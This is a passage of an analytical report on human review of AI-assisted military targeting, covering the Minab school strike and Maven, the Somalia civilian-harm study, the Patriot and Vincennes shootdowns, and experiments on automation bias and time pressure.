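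The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to look for civilians. In 2022 it started a civilian-harm programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and closer analysis of risks before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. It and *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) also report that Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. One person dividing an eight-hour day among 1,000 targets would have 29 seconds for each, while ten people would have nearly five minutes. A team of ten would probably have concentrated on the doubtful cases, but one person couldn't review many of those either.

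### Would more review time have saved the school?

As with the closed ammunition depot, more time reviewing the main record would not have revealed the error, because the correction was somewhere else. Independent verification could have revealed it, in this case by checking a reasonably recent satellite image from outside the target record.

That check might have been quick. If an analyst needed ten minutes to find and study an image of each site, 20 analysts could have checked 1,000 sites in about one working day (167 person-hours). Even at an hour per site, 125 analysts could have finished in an eight-hour day. These times are guesses, and many civilian buildings have no playground to identify them. Suitable images and analysts to read them may also have been scarce in the last days of February, when the order came to prepare an extensive assault. Still, on these estimates, "expediency"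 is a poor excuse. A short delay, or a shorter list for the first day, could have left enough time to check the oldest records.

Time pressure probably did matter, then, because it gave people a reason to skip a particular check. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm had often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He warned that AI could speed up such errors if it merely copied existing military work.

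The public evidence doesn't establish that AI chose the school. EconoTimes cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site as a target. In March, however, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that human error was more likely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post report from the same day, also attributed it to a probable intelligence error. These accounts are compatible if Maven recommended the site from an old database entry. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates the article, which lists reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and the loss of civilian-harm staff.

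David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is very likely, since US procedure requires a human to do so. But it does not establish what evidence the person saw, how long they looked at it, or whether they knew that the software had not checked how old the evidence was.

### The unpublished inquiries

The US military normally assesses the results of a strike in three phases. According to Cohen's sources, analysts had completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third phase, the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As of early July, nobody had ordered that review. The sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike and suspected that leaders wanted to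 avoid embarrassment. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time, because the case needed an investigating body that had no part in the strike.

A general from outside Central Command led that investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report, so the organisation that had run the strike controlled the main evidence about its own conduct. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. Lewis told Newsweek that the biggest risk lay in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". The military did check in this case, but one source said that Central Command had "locked down" the investigation and that only a handful of officers could read what service members had said in interviews. If so, commanders who were still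 choosing targets in Iran could not learn from those interviews.

About two dozen Democratic senators wrote that there was "no justification" for withholding an unclassified account. Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. By 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

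The UN mission has gone further in public than the Pentagon. According to EconoTimes, it cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. That finding falls short of a criminal conviction and does not identify which officer or commander would be responsible.

### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which relays a second Bloomberg report from September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence on civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

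The open-source intelligence and the refreshed targets address the Minab failure most directly, because both can bring in evidence that was missing from the original record. The new flags are also useful, but they may encourage the expectation that Maven will flag any problem, and that expectation did a lot of damage in February. When the same software recommends a target and reassesses the intelligence behind it, the reassessment is not independent verification.

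Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst notices that a barracks has become a clinic, someone still has to update those databases. None of the reported changes sets a minimum review time or restores the civilian-harm team. More flags will also create more work for the people who resolve them. Central Command has not published how many targets the new checks have stopped.

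### What the Somalia study can establish

In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, the US military introduced Maven's computer vision there. He found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Supporters of military AI argue that it can reduce such harm by making targeting more accurate.

Airwars counted the strikes attributed to US forces, and the civilian casualties reported from them, in the two years on either side of that date. The figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version of the study that Shabibi published in The Intercept:

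| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The minimum count of civilian deaths more than tripled while the number of strikes more than doubled, so deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so most of the increase in deaths came from the additional strikes. Maven may also have contributed to the increase in strikes, if it helped the military find more targets, but the counts alone can't establish this.

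The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is also uncertain. If the share rose from about 9 strikes in 64 to about 32 in 153, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. Strikes in part of Somalia also had to meet a standard of near certainty until Trump designated it an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived. A looser standard could raise civilian deaths even without AI.

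The study also has no comparison group of similar strikes without Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The study gives reason to doubt claims that Maven has already made strikes safer for civilians, but it is weak evidence that Maven made them more dangerous. It did not measure review time.

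Individual strikes where Maven's role is known can show more about how people used its output, but few such cases are public. After US strikes in Iraq in 2024, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify the targets. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

Shabibi recounts an earlier case, drawn from Manson's book and NPR's reporting, from the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the three men in the vehicle died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. He says they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so the public does not know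 how long the commander had between the detection and the order to attack, or what else he checked.

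## What went wrong in the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns?

Governments have published much more about the Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns than about any strike in Gaza or Iran. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Tornado and Vincennes investigators had crew statements, and the Vincennes investigators also had the ship's computer recordings. They could compare what the machine displayed with what people believed it displayed, which nobody outside the military can yet do for Lavender or Maven.

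Neither the Patriot nor Aegis, the radar and combat system on the Vincennes, was AI in today's sense. Both run on fixed if-then rules, as the policy group ARI explains, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output, which they usually can't do with a machine-learning model. But tracing a rule afterwards doesn't much help a crew with a minute to decide. The crews' job was close to that of someone reviewing AI-recommended targets today, because they had to decide whether to believe what a computer showed them and whether to fire.

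### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system whose radar and computer track and classify objects in the air and guide missiles towards them. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, it had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

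The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, puts the shootdown at 2:48 a.m. local time. It gives the order of events but no timeline in seconds. The pilot had just begun to descend towards the base. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft, and their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

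Patriot's computer applied its rules as written, but the rules were too broad. They covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a descending Tornado also fit them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The reply that would have saved the aircraft depends on identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. A ground station sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. The codes come in several types, including encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission.

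The battery also lacked the Mode 1 codes that all coalition aircraft were using, and the board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered a Mode 1 query either, so the missing codes may have mattered less than the board suggests.

The lack of an IFF reply was one of the characteristics the computer used to identify a missile. A crew member might naturally have taken that silence as confirmation of the symbol on the screen, but this would have counted the same evidence twice. Independent verification would have had to come from outside the battery, where the crew had few contacts. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the air traffic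 would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The board found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". In some later accounts, they had less than ten seconds. The board's figure is better for the whole decision because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. A shorter figure could be right for part of that minute, such as the time left after the query went unanswered, but the board doesn't report one.

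A minute was long enough for the Patriot crew to benefit from waiting. The board concluded that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In Gaza and at Minab, by contrast, a reviewer who looked at the same record for longer would probably have learned nothing new. Waiting was dangerous for the Patriot crew, though, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed them. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

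The Register (2004) published a description of the crew as "inexperienced US troops" who relied heavily on technology. The board did not dispute the reliance, but it called the crew fully trained. It said their training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on spotting false alarms. More training of that kind might only have made them fire sooner.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

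Ten days later, two Patriot missiles hit an F/A-18C that Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. White died instantly. This time the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The public record of this engagement is much thinner. In the usual account, an officer responded to the supposed missile by ordering the battery to bring its launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the battery was in automatic mode, so once the launchers could fire, the system launched at the target it had already classified. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not mention the order, but its description of the Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" is consistent with this account.

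If that is what happened, nobody reviewed the decision to fire. The officer gave an order about the state of the launchers, and its effect depended on a setting that the officer did not know about or was not thinking about. An official could truthfully say that a human was involved in both this case and the Tornado shootdown. But the crew that shot down the Tornado chose to launch, so their Patriot was working as a decision-support system, while the one that killed White was working as an autonomous weapon.

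The Defense Science Board thought the automatic protocol would be needed against heavy missile attacks, which this war did not involve. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a very accurate classifier raises many false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would flag about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine missiles, and nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The two aircraft that Patriots actually shot down amount to about one in 20,000 flights. The same arithmetic applies to software that searches a large population for a small number of militants.

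Crews who rarely saw a false alarm also had little practice doubting the system. In early 2004 an Army Research Laboratory team began studying the shootdowns at the request of Major General Michael Vane, then chief of air defence artillery. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, Vane was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". His wording blames the crews, although the Army had taught them that trust. Hawley (2017), a laboratory psychologist who had worked on air defence for more than 35 years, wrote about the Army's experience with the system in *Patriot Wars*. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published the study, attributes the two fratricides to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

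### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle when Flight 655 took off. The United States had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, and Iranian gunboats were harassing merchant ships. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reports that gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter at 06:15 UTC. At 06:43 the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats. The Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters during the fight.

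The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly hit the US frigate Stark the year before. Intelligence reports had warned of Iranian action around the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. Flight 655 was due to leave the airfield at 06:20 but took off 27 minutes late.

The ship's recordings and the witnesses' accounts give the following sequence. Distances are from the Vincennes in nautical miles.

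| Time (UTC) | Recorded distance and altitude | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | Radar detects the airliner, and an operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The aircraft continues to climb towards the ship |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The Vincennes begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
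| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its regional commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The frigate Sides gives a last warning; reports of a descent begin late in this minute |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
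| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits the airliner |

How long the decision took depends on where one starts counting. Fogarty counted about 3 minutes 40 seconds from the moment Captain Will Rogers learned of a possible threat to the decision to fire. General George Crist, head of Central Command, reviewed the investigation and estimated that Rogers actually had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within ten miles. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision.

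These figures don't measure how long Rogers spent checking the aircraft's identity. He thought the gunboats were the more immediate danger, so he kept his own display on them and relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft. After the gun jammed, the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring its other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre, where the crew was tracking the aircraft.

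The crew as a whole had more time. The investigation lists 17 positions in the ship's air-defence watch. If ten of the people in those positions had each spent three minutes on the airliner, the total would have been 1,800 person-seconds, or 90 times the 20 seconds that B. described in Gaza. That estimate is only illustrative, but the Vincennes plainly had enough people and time for somebody to read an altitude off a screen.

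### How the airliner became an F-14

Flight 655 was first labeled "unknown assumed enemy" because standing orders required ships to treat every aircraft coming from Iran that way, regardless of its behavior. Crist later ordered a correction to that guidance. The identification supervisor checked a schedule of commercial flights when the aircraft first appeared, but Flight 655 was late, so no scheduled departure matched the time.

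The supervisor then reported a Mode II IFF code, 1100. Mode II is military, and the ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using that code. But Flight 655 was transmitting only in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use, and its code was 6760.

According to Fogarty, the supervisor attached another aircraft's code to the airliner. The supervisor had selected Flight 655 on the display as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the zone from which the supervisor's IFF indicator accepted replies stayed near the airfield because an operator had to move it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have answered the query, and its code would have appeared to come from the airliner. The main Aegis computer, which matches replies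 to tracks, never recorded a military code for Flight 655.

Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the ship's commanders. At 06:51 an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the call, but the "F-14" tag stayed on the screens.

The regional commander's approval added no independent verification either, because he had no usable live data to check the identification. He heard from the Vincennes that an F-14 was approaching, and agreed to the ship's plan to fire if the aircraft did not turn away, provided the ship warned it first.

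People on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the aircraft more accurately. Two of its crew recalled judging it to be an Iranian commercial flight and telling the officer supervising the ship's combat operations, who did not recall hearing it. Their captain concluded that the aircraft was not a threat after considering how far it would pass from his ship, an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar emissions and the record of earlier flights. He seems to have accepted that it might be an F-14 and still doubted that it was attacking. His judgement is a useful comparison because he had roughly the same few minutes as the captain of the Vincennes, but nobody was shooting at the Sides and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

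The Vincennes sent nine radio warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international civilian one, and got no answer. Several of the warnings on the military frequency were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14". Crowe called the airliner's failure to respond "significantly negligent". Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and air traffic control to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and that the standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. *Excerpts From Report of Icao Fact-Finding Investigation* (1989), from the UN's civil aviation agency, records that the flight crew was properly qualified and that nothing indicated they were physically or psychologically unfit. As with the Tornado, the shooters gave too much weight to silence, which could mean a hostile aircraft but also a friendly or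 civilian one that had not heard or could not answer.

### The descent that never happened

Flight 655 climbed from take-off until the missiles hit it. Rogers received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed information over the crew's headsets, then began reporting that it was descending. He was yelling towards the end, and later said that he spoke in every gap on the circuit because he feared the commanders were forgetting the aircraft during the gun battle.

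The officer beside Rogers who was responsible for the air picture passed these reports on as fact. Crist wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the officer would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

The design of the displays made this mistake easier to make. The ship's four large screens could show an aircraft's position, course, speed and identity label, but not its altitude in real time. To see whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller console, remember it and look again. But in this case one look should have raised a doubt, because the coordinator believed the aircraft was coming down from about 11,000 feet and the console would have shown around 12,000.

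Rogers had also rearranged the watch before the ship reached the Gulf. He put his most trusted air-warfare officer at his side, which left an inexperienced officer at the console that normally coordinated air defence. Crist concluded that the change removed a double check on the information. The inexperienced officer also had trouble with the firing procedure, and another operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times before the officer completed the authorisation.

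No one knows for certain why the coordinator reported a descent. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is coming unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have confused altitude with range, which really was falling, or might have read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

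The reuse of a track number may also have caused confusion. The Vincennes first called the airliner track 4474, then adopted the Sides's number for it, 4131. A British warship soon transmitted 4474 as the track number for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and one operator on the Vincennes looked at that track for five seconds. The friendly aircraft's speed was 448 knots. After the shootdown, the Vincennes reported that its target had been flying at 445 knots, though the airliner's recorded speed was about 380. The similarity between the reported speed and the friendly aircraft's speed may be a coincidence, and Fogarty concluded that no mix-up of tracks had occurred.

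Without the recordings, the inquiry could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the descent. Three other members of the watch supported the coordinator's belief, although Crowe was not sure they had reached it independently. Several operators remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or near the time of launch. The aircraft actually passed through that altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, while falling into the sea. The witnesses probably merged their memories from before and after the impact.

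Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. Crowe thought a correct altitude was unlikely to have settled whether the aircraft was a threat, because it could still have attacked from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had already let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark at which he had said he would fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals suggesting an attack. This gave him more than a minute, but the most alarming new information he received in that time was false.

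### Different errors, different remedies

On the Vincennes, the computer's track data was right, but people acted on a mistaken account of it. Fogarty said that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from the ship's command system. The Patriot computers misclassified both aircraft. One crew accepted the classification, and in the other case the system apparently fired automatically based on it. A general instruction to distrust the computer could have saved the Tornado but not Flight 655.

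The Vincennes case is therefore a poor example of automation bias, although people often cite it in discussions of automated weapons. The officer at Rogers's side trusted a colleague more than the machine. The system's design was partly to blame, because the separate IFF indicator made it easy to assign a code to the wrong aircraft. But being more sceptical of computers in general would not have helped the crew decide which of their two sources to doubt.

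Both crews needed someone to check the claim that made the aircraft look hostile. The Patriot crew needed to ask whether anything besides the Tornado's flight profile and lack of an identification signal suggested a missile. On the Vincennes, someone needed to ask where the military code attributed to Flight 655 had come from and read the plane's altitude. The same problem can arise when a commander approves an AI-generated target nomination after hearing only an analyst's summary, especially if the summary doesn't identify the algorithm's findings, as was the case with reports to senior commanders in Gaza.

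The crews also faced a different kind of time pressure from most people who review targets. The Patriot crew and Rogers believed that waiting could kill them, so air defence has the strongest case for exemption from any minimum review time. A suspected militant asleep at home, or a building on a list prepared before a war, seldom poses that kind of danger to the reviewer, so a short review in those cases needs a stronger justification than these crews had.

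### Who answered for the deaths

The US investigation of the Tornado shootdown concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, and it attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it named eight contributory factors, five of which concerned how the Americans had programmed, trained on or operated the Patriot. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the board's findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. That was a fair description, but the crew killed two allies while following its rules, so the people who wrote those rules also bear some responsibility.

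The first official account of Flight 655 made the shootdown look more reasonable than it was. Crowe initially said that the plane was outside its air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour, but Fogarty found that it was inside the corridor, climbing and flying more slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

When the findings began to leak, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame had fallen on the crew, not on Aegis. The final report said that Aegis had worked well and the crew had made mistakes, but it found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US naval personnel. It said that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly near a battle. Crowe gave Iran the principal responsibility.

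One officer came close to formal punishment. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigation faulted Lieutenant Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying the information he gave Rogers. Crist had issued an administrative censure, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, told Crist to withdraw it, according to a memorandum in another copy of the Department of Defense report. The officer's name is redacted in the published copy. Snopes' *Did the U.S. Navy Shoot Down an Iranian Passenger Jet in 1988* (2018) notes that some of the crew later received medals.

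The Pentagon cleared the Vincennes crew of misconduct, although Crowe acknowledged that they had made errors. That left no individual American formally responsible for 290 deaths. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that covers both the Vincennes and the Patriot cases, focuses on earlier flaws in how armed forces acquire systems and develop software. It describes a similar pattern after the destroyer John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, when the Navy at first blamed the crew but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

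In May 1989, Iran brought a case against the United States before the International Court of Justice, arguing that the Vincennes had destroyed the airliner in Iranian airspace. President Ronald Reagan had sent Iran a note expressing deep regret, though not a formal apology, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability. No court ruled on whether the crew's checks had been adequate.

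### What the inquiries changed

The Vincennes investigation led to instructions to improve both the displays and the training. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF indicator's reply zone follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial information from the rest. A sailor who could see the word "ascending" beside an aircraft would need about a second to notice that a colleague had wrongly reported it as descending. These changes would have addressed the actual errors without giving the captain more time.

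Fogarty also wanted crews to train among simulated airliners. He proposed an exercise in which some incoming target drones would fly like commercial aircraft and send civilian codes while others simulated the enemy, so a crew that fired at everything would fail. He recommended further study of stress in combat crews and told Rogers to strengthen the air-defence coordinator's position. He also advised that the officer overseeing the air picture should not also have to handle radio reports to the regional command. Carlucci approved the report for action with Crist's and Crowe's changes, including Crist's suggestion of battle simulations that measure how overload affects the people involved.

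After the loss of the Tornado, the Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that it was carrying out the board's recommendations, including research into how the aircraft's IFF equipment failed and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command added a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Either measure might have alerted the Tornado's crew to the fault. The force already had procedures for an aircraft without working IFF, but a crew could use them only if it knew the equipment had failed.

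The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and better links between air-defence systems, because it found that a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". It most sharply criticised the Mode 4 identification system, which had performed very poorly in Iraq. The same fault had appeared in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that a lasting fix had never attracted enough support.

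## Does more time make human review better?

The Patriot and Vincennes crews had a few minutes at most, and they might have done better with more time. Psychologists can test that idea in ways accident investigators can't, by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they accept it.

The test closest to the military case used future US Army officers. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide whether each one was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. An adviser, introduced as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an answer that was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their own. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had taken the same test in 2022.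 To match the cadets, the comparison group included only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9%. Those percentages are based on all the easier rounds, including ones where the AI's advice was right. When the researchers counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit the cadets' training. Skill may also have mattered, because the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. But the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

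The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is right. The study's rates of about 44% for cadets and 45% for the public, which would make it by far the more common error, are probably much too high. The paper describes keeping only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the 516 rounds behind the cadets' figure seem to include nearly every easier round with an AI adviser. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and had an AI adviser in 44% of them, there would be about 519 such rounds. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched answers, so a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI agreed with, would have counted as averse. The same method would make the rates of following wrong advice somewhat too low, because a cadet who had already made the AI's mistake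 would not have switched.

The public's answers came from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Few people were in that last group, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

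Cadets also switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6%), while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible as long as the assurance is true. In Gaza, B. attributed the short checks to the belief that Lavender was usually right, but that belief rested on a sample that may not have represented the later list.

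None of this shows what more time would do, because the rounds differed in both length and how much of the aircraft was hidden, and nobody had more than ten seconds.

### Unlimited time without the evidence

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants, who could take as long as they liked to decide. Each participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which kind it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, and the participant could reverse their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

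When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes. Those who changed their answer had initially been less confident, at about 49% in the first experiment compared with 66% for those who kept theirs.

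The participants had unlimited time to think, but the symbol had disappeared, so they had nothing to check the robot's opinion against. An officer rereading a target folder that leaves out the fact that matters is in much the same position. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and far fewer gave in to wrong advice. The comparison is only suggestive because the participants, advisers and tasks all differed. Holbrook and colleagues also say they were not trying to model how the military identifies targets.

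### Experiments that changed the time limit

Early experiments suggested that people rely more on an automated aid when they have less time, which helped when the aid was highly reliable and hurt when it was not. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) reported this pattern in a simulated drone task where people searched for targets. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, explains why time pressure could help. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people in a hurry followed it and did at least as well. The follow-up suggests that this benefit is limited to targets that are hard to find.

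Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might keep people from relying too little on good automation. Applying that idea to targeting would be a mistake, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of review quality. If 90% of the software's 1,000 nominations are correct and a reviewer approves them all, the reviewer's decisions are 90% accurate, but the catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects, is zero.

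*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes another experiment, closer to military planning. Participants matched missiles to missions on a schedule that tightened towards the end. As it tightened, they used the automation more often, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly.

Later results were more mixed. Rieger and Manzey (2020) had people screen X-rays of luggage, with as little as 4.5 seconds for each image and with an aid of high or low reliability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as a case where people relied on the machine less when time was short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes another experiment in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first decision and accept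 the AI's. Both results make sense if weighing advice also takes time, because a hurried person may go with a first impression, whether it came from the machine or from their own eyes.

The newest experiments mostly support the older view that people rely more on automation under time pressure, but they give less support to the idea that extra seconds help people catch errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people in the United States pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair was the same person. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial-recognition system that they knew to be 92.3% accurate, and answered again. The system's help improved their accuracy most under the tighter limits. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell at all three durations. They still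 did worse on average than the system alone, which means they also overruled it when it was right.

In this study, the system was wrong about only two of the 26 pairs at each duration, which is too few to tell precisely how the catch rate changed with time. A second limitation is that the faces disappeared before people answered, so nobody could look again after seeing the system's answer. An earlier version of the experiment, with faces that turned out to be too easy, showed the same pattern, but the effect was not statistically significant.

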